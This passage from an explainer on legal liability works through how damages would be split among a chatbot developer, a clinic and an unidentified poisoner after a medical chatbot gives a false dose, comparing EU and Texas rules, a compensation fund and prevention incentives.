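The difference grows if the developer goes bankrupt. Under several liability, the patient receives $100,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient still receives $1,000,000, but the clinic pays all of it despite being only 10 percent responsible. That is harsh on a small clinic. The argument for it is that the clinic chose to use the chatbot and could have bought insurance, while the patient did nothing wrong.

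The right-hand column applies under the new EU rules, because manufacturers liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, and a third party's act does not reduce what they owe. In the United States, the rules vary by state. Texas, for example, generally makes a defendant pay the full amount only if its own share is more than half, and lets jurors assign a share to an unknown criminal, so the patient could expect $400,000 there. If jurors could not assign the missing poisoner a share, the developer's share would become 75 percent and the clinic's 25 percent, and the patient would recover the full amount even if each paid only its own share. The American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose recommendations courts often follow, proposes that anyone liable for failing to guard against a specific deliberate wrong should also cover the wrongdoer's share.

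A fund could cover the poisoner's share without ruining the clinic. If 100 developers of medical chatbots split the missing $600,000, each would pay $6,000.

Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, distinguish compensation from stopping, correcting and preventing a harm. A developer could pay the patient in full and leave the false dose in the model. But the rule for dividing damages also affects prevention. Suppose a dose check would cost the developer $500,000 and prevent exactly one such injury. Installing it would save the developer money if it expected to pay $750,000 in damages, but not if it expected to pay $300,000.
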